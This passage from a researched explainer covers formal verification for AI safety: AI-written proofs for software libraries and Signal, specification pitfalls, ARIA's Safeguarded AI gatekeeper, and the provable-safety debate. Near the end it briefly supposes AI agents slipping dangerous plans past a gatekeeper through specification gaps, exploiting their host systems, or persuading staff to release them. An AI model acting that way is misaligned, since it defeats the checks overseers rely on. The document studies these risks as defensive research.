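| Bytes requested | 40 | 40 |
| Limit in the faulty code | 64 | 64 |
| Bytes remaining | 64 | 24 |
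| Bytes read beyond the end | 0 | 16 |

Reading beyond the end can crash a program or leak data, and any normal user of this library could trigger it.

Lim and colleagues examined 29 of the libraries whose proofs are public. On average, the harnesses call 22.1 percent of the functions a library offers. The figure is 58 percent for zlib and 6.5 percent for cJSON, a library for the JSON data format. These figures probably understate how much code the proofs cover, because the functions that the harnesses call may call others.

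Their alternative is a harness that treats its input as a list of operations, such as "open, read 40, read 40, close", and skips any that the library's documentation forbids. A theorem about every input then covers every permitted sequence of calls. AI agents wrote such harnesses for the 29 libraries, and the average share of functions called rose to 89.3 percent. Ordinary fuzzing with the new harnesses found more bugs.

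Lim and colleagues have released these theorems as open challenges. Proving them will be harder because the library keeps state between calls and the number of calls has no fixed limit. In the example, the proof needs the invariant that the reading position never passes the end of the file, much as the cruise-control proof needed one about braking distance. The team left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two encryption libraries with more than 2,000 functions each, because people could not properly review a harness that long.

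Agents can also do some of this work for existing verifiers. In *Towards Agentic Proof Harness Engineering* (2026), agents prepared parts of two widely used programs, curl and libuv, for verification, and existing tools then found faults already known from the programs' history.

A test harness that caught every crash would still miss most logic bugs, in which software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should work. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that these bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. For example, a refund system that pays the wrong customer keeps running normally.

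### Signal's encryption

In November 2026, Google DeepMind aimed to prove a more meaningful property. Its system AlphaProof Code proved the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal down to the machine instructions. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports a proof of over three million lines of Lean, while other accounts report more than six million.

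Schock (2026) reports in *AlphaProof Code* that human experts decided what to prove and AI agents wrote the proofs in four weeks. People had to review only about 1 percent of the code. The team also put two previously fixed bugs back into a separate copy of the code, and both times the system proved that the copy was unsafe. This is a useful check on the specification, because a requirement that was too weak might have let the bugs through, but it gives little evidence about kinds of bug that nobody has seen before.

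EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the proof covers a test program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole Signal library.

### Deciding what to prove

If AI can write the proofs, the scarce skill is deciding what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that a checked proof shows only that a theorem follows from a particular model and its assumptions. The model may not match the program, and the theorem may not express the intended property.

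They give an example of each problem. Researchers asked Claude for a formal model of etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines. Claude returned essentially the specification from the paper that introduced the underlying protocol. The model passed every check but bore little resemblance to etcd's code. In the other example, an AI translator had to formalise a deliberately false step, "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the correct value is 45). The translator declared x to be a whole number, but no whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable.

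The Anthropic and Theorem project largely avoids the first problem by reasoning about the compiled program itself. The harness, the formal description of the processor and Linux, and Rocq's checker still have to be right. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, considers this a lot to trust. He wants engineers to name the properties they proved instead of calling software "formally verified", and notes that even well-known verified systems such as seL4 had bugs.

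One such bug was in code that a proof did not cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib and finding a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs run on. A proof about the complete compiled program would have had to cover that code.

All the critics see some value in the work. Tolmach and Klaus begin with the example of Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. He had Claude formalise one of the company's software packages, and a couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of corrections. A partial formalisation is enough for finding bugs, because an engineer can confirm a bug by running the program, but a guarantee needs a specification that someone has checked.

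### What AI components gain

Cedar's rule engine is an unusually good candidate for AI-written proofs because its specification already exists. So far, its developers have only tested whether the compiled program makes the same decisions as their Lean model. They could ask for a proof that it always does. The program is well within the size range of the libraries above. NASA's Copilot monitors also have exact specifications, and a proof about the compiled monitor would remove the need to trust the compiler.

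The library theorems do not cover two requirements of controllers and monitors. These programs must respond on time, but "ends normally" sets no deadline. They must also run for as long as the machine does, and a limit of 64 MB covers only about 28 hours for a monitor that reads 64 bytes ten times a second.

The code that runs a neural network can also benefit from such proofs, because a proof about code compiled for a simple processor can account for rounding. The current method cannot model graphics processors.

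A proof that this code never crashes doesn't show that the network's answers are good. For TaxiNet, the harness would need a check that the reported position matches the image, and nobody can write one. The wildfire detector does have a requirement to check, but most of the blur queries timed out. AI may help indirectly by writing better verifiers, as it did with Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition.

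A software library is easier to reason about than a trained network because its programmers wrote each bounds check for a reason, and a prover can often recover that reason as an invariant. Training leaves no such reasons in a network's weights. Finding a violation in a ReLU network is also NP-complete, so most computer scientists would expect some true statements about such networks to have no short proof for even a better prover to find.

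## The UK's Safeguarded AI programme and the case for narrow systems first

Now that AI can write proofs about ordinary software, it is more realistic to begin with small verified systems and work towards broader ones. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, is paying for an attempt to do this through its £59m Safeguarded AI programme, which began in mid-2024 and should end in late 2027. ARIA first planned to put the most capable AI models behind a formal check, but in 2026 it turned to verifying security software.

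### The gatekeeper

The original plan is a version of "guaranteed safe AI", which David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, and colleagues set out in a 2024 paper. They proposed that an AI system should come with a proof of safety, which requires three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the outputs meet the specification if the world model is right. A gatekeeper built from these parts releases only outputs with a valid proof.

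Suppose an AI plans how to charge a battery that supplies a factory. According to the world model, the factory uses between 3 and 5 MWh each hour, and the charger can add up to 4. The specification requires the battery to hold at least 20 MWh at the end of every hour, which is enough to shut the factory down safely. If the battery starts with 30 MWh, the gatekeeper treats two plans as follows:

| Charging in each hour | Lowest possible level after each hour | Decision |
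|---|---|---|
| 0, 2 and 4 MWh | 25, 22 and 21 MWh | Release |
| 0, 0 and 4 MWh | 25, 20 and 19 MWh | Block |

The gatekeeper can check the plan without information about how the AI chose it, so the AI can be as complicated as its developers like. But the guarantee depends on how accurate the world model is. For example, if a cold spell raises demand to 7 MWh an hour, the approved plan leaves 18 MWh after two hours.

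Many tasks also involve harm that nobody can rule out. In a clinical trial, for example, some patients will get worse whatever the AI recommends. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's current director, Ammann, describes specifications that instead limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing.

### Why ARIA changed course

The programme began with three strands. One was to build tools for writing world models and checking proofs, and another was to apply them in fields such as energy networks and clinical trials. The remaining strand was to develop the machine learning that the gatekeeper needed, and ARIA planned to give a non-profit organisation £18m to do this.

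In late 2025, ARIA dropped the machine-learning strand and moved the £18m into tools. It then reviewed the applications. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main focus. Ammann's May 2026 thesis sets out the new programme.

ARIA attributes both changes to the speed of AI progress. It concluded that better tools for the next generation of AI would achieve more than a specialised AI built to use existing tools. The library proofs that Claude, a general-purpose model, later wrote suggest this was a good decision.

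The other reason is that ARIA has rejected the hypothesis that developers might withhold the riskiest models from open release. Its plan to demonstrate a much safer way to give people access to powerful AI than a general chat service depended on that hypothesis. A gatekeeper offers the public little protection, however good its proofs are, if anyone can use an equally capable model without one. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

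The first-phase projects, including those on energy, driving and clinical trials, continue to their scheduled completion, and ARIA was considering extending a few of them. One project, SAILS, studies pharmaceutical supply chains. Its team has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and is now working with companies to build and test AI tools. This is groundwork for verified systems, and the cancelled round was meant to take such work to deployment.

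### Security software first

In May 2026, ARIA offered £20m for verified security software. Its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), argues that defenders can in principle defeat attacks that consist only of sending data to a program. Such an attack works by putting the program into a state its designers did not intend. If the designers can specify everything the program may do, and prove that it does nothing else, the attacker has no unintended state to exploit.

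This makes security software a narrow domain even when the program is large. Its environment is mostly other software and hardware, which engineers can describe far more exactly than weather or traffic. The argument doesn't cover phishing, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers or physical side channels, such as secrets that leak through a chip's power consumption. ARIA estimates that the attacks it does cover account for only 30 to 40 percent of the total cost of cyberattacks.

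ARIA plans to fund three to six teams that build and verify components, and one independent team that attacks them. The teams work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks for building and proving, one for the attack and one for choosing the next target. The attackers can watch the whole development process. The first projects were to start on 1 September 2026 and all end by 30 November 2027, which leaves time for eight cycles.

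The attacks on proved components are a good test of what a proof checker cannot check. ARIA warns that a specification may be incomplete, that engineers may overlook a real route of attack, and that the parts they trust without proof may fail. A successful attack would almost always reveal one of these faults.

One of the funded projects, Keystone, involves researchers at Imperial College London and EPFL. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) explains that they want to verify the software that runs language models for users. This software is an appealing target because it has an unusually clean specification, a mathematical function that computes the next piece of text from the model's weights and the preceding text. To run faster, the software takes shortcuts, such as reusing earlier calculations and processing several requests together, and the team wants to prove that the result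 still matches the function.

Rounding will probably complicate this, because a model can give slightly different results when the number of requests processed together changes. The Keystone team will have to fix the order of the arithmetic or state how far the result may differ. Even a perfect proof would show only that the software delivers the model's answers accurately, including any instructions for an attack.

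Keystone had only recently begun when its description appeared in November 2026. On 18 November, ARIA still said on its *Safeguarded AI* page that it would announce the successful teams in the coming months.

Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving surveyed formal-methods experts for a June 2026 study. According to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), the study examined whether formal methods could do much to secure the systems that AI runs on. That is a more modest question than whether they could make the AI itself safe. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. According to the agenda, verification is likely to protect many vulnerable components but not to eliminate every risk.

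### The steps after security software

Ammann expects applications to move from security software to programs that run on many processors at once, then to embedded systems and physical machines. Work on theory and tools goes on in parallel. The table combines these plans into five steps, with timing from ARIA, and the last column lists a suggested result for each step that would show progress.

| Step | Timing | Result that would show progress |
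|---|---|---|
| Verified software parts | September 2026 to November 2027 | A widely used component withstands expert attackers and stays proved through a year of updates |
| Controllers with a monitor and a backup | No date | A machine operates for months under a proof that covers its monitor, its backup and the switch between them |
| Combining separately proved parts | Theory and tools by the end of 2027 | Engineers replace one part of a machine and have to repeat only that part's proof |
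| Richer models of uncertainty | Theory and tools by the end of 2027 | A calculated limit on failures holds in conditions that were missing from the data |
| Tools for auditing specifications | By the end of 2027 | Reviewers who use the tools find more deliberately planted mistakes than reviewers who don't |

The main obstacle to verifying software is that manufacturers usually specify a processor's behaviour in prose documents hundreds of pages long, with ambiguities that come to light when two implementations disagree. The problem is worse when several processor cores share memory, because one core may see another's changes in an unexpected order, and researchers are still working out the exact rules for this ordering. The effort needed for a proof has also grown quickly with the size of the program, and ARIA hopes AI will change that.

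The second step is the Simplex arrangement used on aircraft, with a proof that covers the main controller, monitor and backup together. Sensors, timing and the choice of backup are obstacles here too. Nobody can write down the set of safe states by hand for a system like a power grid, so Ammann hopes that AI will find neural certificates for it. ARIA has not decided whether to open another call for applications in 2027, so this step is not firmly scheduled.

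### Combining separate proofs

The battery's guarantee assumes that the factory never uses more than 5 MWh an hour. Suppose the factory's control software has its own proof that it keeps to that limit in any hour that starts with at least 20 MWh in the battery. Each proof assumes what the other guarantees, which looks circular.

It works here because of the order of events. The battery starts with 30 MWh, so the factory keeps to its limit during the first hour. The charging plan therefore leaves at least 20 MWh at the end of that hour, so the factory keeps to its limit during the second, and so on until the plan ends.

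Without such an order, the reasoning can fail. Suppose program A is guaranteed to output 0 whenever program B does, and B is guaranteed to output 0 whenever A does. Both can output 1 without violating either guarantee, so the guarantees don't prove that both output 0.

Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning, and they hope to use it to build proofs about large systems from proofs about small ones. In April 2026, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who both lead theory projects in ARIA's programme, published a paper applying it to Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function assigns a number to each state of a machine. If the number always falls as the machine runs, the machine settles down instead of swinging out of control.

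A real machine is harder to verify because its parts need different kinds of mathematics. The cruise-control proof uses a logic of continuous motion, the analysis of TaxiNet's camera used a Markov chain, and Claude's library proofs are in Rocq. Engineers have no standard way to combine such proofs into a guarantee about a whole car. ARIA is funding 22 theory projects to work towards languages that can express all of these kinds of mathematics. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page on the theory teams, a certificate would then show that a controller combined with a world model satisfies its specification. Ammann compares the most ambitious version of this work to the relational model, the 1970 theory behind most business databases, which took many years to spread. The programme has about one year left.

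Probabilistic guarantees get weaker when engineers combine them. If a machine depends on ten parts that each have at most a 1 percent chance of failing, the machine could have up to a 10 percent chance of failing, because the failures might never coincide. To bring the total down to 1 percent, each part needs a limit of 0.1 percent. Showing this by testing, at 95 percent confidence, takes about 3,000 trials without a failure for each part, instead of about 300 for a 1 percent limit.

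Combining layers of conventional hardware and software is easier, and AI has made it faster. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person used consumer AI subscriptions to build and verify a system in five weeks, from the application down to a chip design ready for manufacture. The author specializes in formal methods and does not claim that other researchers would get the same result. The proofs for each layer can also vary in strength, and a guarantee about the whole system is no stronger than the weakest of them.

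### Uncertainty without a known probability

The TaxiNet analyses showed how an average error rate can mislead. Ammann wants world models to represent both cases where people can estimate a probability and cases of what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where people can't justify any single figure.

One approach is to calculate with a range. Suppose the engineers know only that the chance of a surge in demand in any hour is between 1 and 5 percent, whatever happened in earlier hours. The chance of at least one surge in a day is then between

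1 − 0.99²⁴ = 21 percent and 1 − 0.95²⁴ = 71 percent.

A single estimate of 3 percent would give 52 percent without showing how little the engineers know. The words "whatever happened in earlier hours" make the range valid even if surges come in clusters.

Ranges wide enough to be correct are often too wide to be useful. In the earlier example of a camera and low sun, the network misread 80 percent of images with glare, so an upper limit on the chance of a misreading would have to be 80 percent to hold whatever happened before. The chance of three misreadings in a row would then be at most 0.8³, or 51 percent, which is 40 times the true figure. A better model would include glare, but the people building it would have to anticipate that glare matters.

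### Auditing the specification

When AI writes the proofs, people mainly have to check the specification. Keles observes that people used to ask how to prove a property and now ask what they can prove about a system.

The battery's specification sets a limit only at the end of each hour, a mistake that a reader could easily miss. In the last hour of the approved plan, the battery may start with 22 MWh. If the factory uses 5 MWh in the first half-hour and the charger adds 4 MWh in the second, the level falls to 17 MWh and then recovers to 21. The gatekeeper approves this plan even though the factory could not shut down safely halfway through the hour.

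An auditing tool could search for runs that satisfy the specification but look suspicious, then show them to an engineer. Ammann wants tools that reveal such edge cases and hidden assumptions. These tools would depend on the engineer recognising a bad run, which is easy with one battery but hard with a national grid with thousands of changing quantities.

Proof cannot settle the non-technical choices in a specification. For example, a specification for the grid has to set a limit on the risk of blackouts, and a hospital and an electricity company may disagree about how much risk is acceptable. ARIA funds a separate strand on how to make such choices legitimately.

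### A similar plan for machines that use general models

Academic researchers have arrived at a similar sequence for self-driving cars, drones and robots that contain foundation models (large models trained for many purposes). *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which such a model can interpret a scene or suggest a plan but cannot control the machine directly. The model turns camera images into a list of objects and their positions. Conventional software processes the list, and a monitor hands control to a verified backup when the assumptions behind the guarantee no longer hold.

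The difficulty then lies in getting the list right. If the model leaves out a pedestrian, the car can hit someone even if all the later reasoning is correct. Zheng and colleagues therefore want each entry to include its uncertainty, source and the conditions under which it is valid. They accept that testing will remain necessary where nobody can prove that the description matches the scene.

They arrange the work by how easily someone can check the result:

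1. Use foundation models for tasks with a clear test of correctness, such as translating code or proposing invariants, and have a separate program check every answer.
2. Show that guarantees about parts combine into guarantees about realistic machines, and survive the replacement of a part.
3. Certify complete autonomous machines that have a monitor and a safe backup, and keep the evidence up to date while they operate.
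4. Only then attempt to verify larger models directly, beginning with small models that act as guardrails and planners for a single field.

In both plans, AI should propose and an independent program should check its proposals. Zheng and colleagues put combining proofs before certified machines. That order seems more natural, since a machine with a monitor and a backup is already a combination of parts. ARIA has funding and a deadline, while the academic agenda gives no dates.

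Neither plan depends on proving that a general-purpose model is safe. Zheng and colleagues call this a "valuable grand challenge" but think people should not have to solve it before building trustworthy machines.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) claimed much more in *Provably safe systems*. They argued that people could build artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities or better) that provably meets human requirements. They expected this to become feasible soon and described it as the only way to guarantee safe, controlled general AI.

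Dickson disputes this in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, and Hatfield-Dodds has raised similar objections. They argue that a proof applies to a model, and that nobody can model the physical world and human harm well enough for strong guarantees. Dickson points out that today's drones come without any proof that they cannot crash or hurt someone. A drone is far simpler than an AI that can affect a whole economy.

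Defenders reply that a model can be useful without being accurate, provided it errs on the safe side. The battery's world model bounds the factory's demand rather than predicting it. The cruise-control proof likewise allows for any braking by the car in front, up to a stated maximum.

This caution limits which plans the gatekeeper can approve. If the charger supplies at most 4 MWh an hour and demand may reach 5, the battery can lose 1 MWh an hour, so the gatekeeper can approve a plan for up to ten hours. If the engineers allow for demand of 7, the battery can lose 3 MWh an hour and the longest plan is three hours. The factory might accept that. However, a gatekeeper for an AI that designs new medicines would approve nothing, because nobody can set a reliable limit on what an untested molecule will do in the human body, so a cautious model has to treat every new molecule as possibly lethal.

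The defence therefore works where harm depends on a few measurable quantities and the worst case is still tolerable. Tegmark and Omohundro's claim holds only if the defence works everywhere, and neither they nor ARIA has shown how it could.

In a reply to *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, a proponent of the approach wrote that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and predicted that this would "open the floodgates" to safety applications. The proofs that AI has since written for software libraries and for Signal's encryption support the first prediction. The applications have followed mainly in software, where engineers can describe the surroundings precisely. This is roughly what one would expect if the critics are right that finding proofs was never the main obstacle in the physical world.

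*Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* takes a similar view of the limits of proof, though from a more sympathetic position. It proposes using AI-written proofs to harden critical infrastructure, which is close to what ARIA now does.

### What success on narrow systems predicts

Some of the work on narrow systems carries over directly to broader ones. A proof checker works the same way whether a theorem is about a battery or a continent's power grid. Faster solvers and better rules for combining proofs would help with any system that has a precise requirement. The networks that took Reluplex days to check now take seconds, which is good reason to expect verifiers to handle larger systems over the next few years.

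Methods for writing formal requirements have not improved as solvers have, and even a thousandfold increase in solver speed would not help anyone write a formula for "do not help anyone cause harm". Success on narrow systems is therefore good evidence about larger systems whose requirements are just as precise, such as a whole railway signalling network. It is weak evidence about a general assistant, because the narrow cases did not involve the hardest part of the problem, which is stating the requirements precisely.

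One possible answer is to divide a general system's work into bounded tasks and verify each one, but research on AI agents gives some reason to doubt this would be enough. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* covers 38 studies and finds that runtime monitoring is the only approach with demonstrated use in production, and that its guarantees cover only a single step or a short sequence. In one study of agents that carry out transactions, blocking most individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safely completed tasks. For example, an agent might stop halfway through a job and leave it in a harmful state. Verification would also need a requirement that covers the whole task, and someone would have to write one for every task the agent might do.

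Dividing the work also loses much of the appeal of a general system, because each new task needs a world model and a specification before the AI can start. Companies will do this for a power station, where a mistake could cost millions, but they are unlikely to do it for the thousands of small jobs that people now give to a chatbot.

### If general AI arrives first

ARIA published the original thesis for its Safeguarded AI programme in early 2024. Within two years, progress in general models had led it to abandon the programme's machine-learning strand and its plan for a safer route to powerful AI. The remaining steps have no dates beyond 2027, and those that involve physical machines have hardly any dates.

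Faster AI also speeds up verification, but it speeds up some steps much more than others. AI can search for proofs continuously, while flight tests, measurements of real sensors, negotiations about acceptable risk and regulatory approval still take months or years. The likely result is that verified software keeps up reasonably well with advances in AI and verified machines fall behind.

The method also relies on the AI systems whose progress makes it urgent. A proof checker removes the need to trust the AI that wrote a proof, but AI will also help to write the world models and specifications, and no such checker exists for those. A model trying to get a dangerous plan past a gatekeeper would be more likely to succeed by leaving a gap in the specification than by forging a proof. Ammann lists as an open question whether the programme should assume that the most capable models remain "reasonably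 steerable through 2030".

Verified software could still help if general AI comes first, because it can limit what an AI does without anyone having to define good behaviour. *AI Security Priorities* warns that AI agents might exploit weaknesses in the systems they run on. A company could run an untrusted agent inside a verified boundary, much as the verified kernel in DARPA's helicopter kept attackers away from the flight controls. The boundary would have to meet a short, precise requirement that the agent can't read or change anything outside its compartment. This doesn't protect against an agent that persuades an employee to let it out, a kind of attack ARIA's cybersecurity call leaves aside. It also doesn't prevent harm the agent causes through access the company gave it on purpose.
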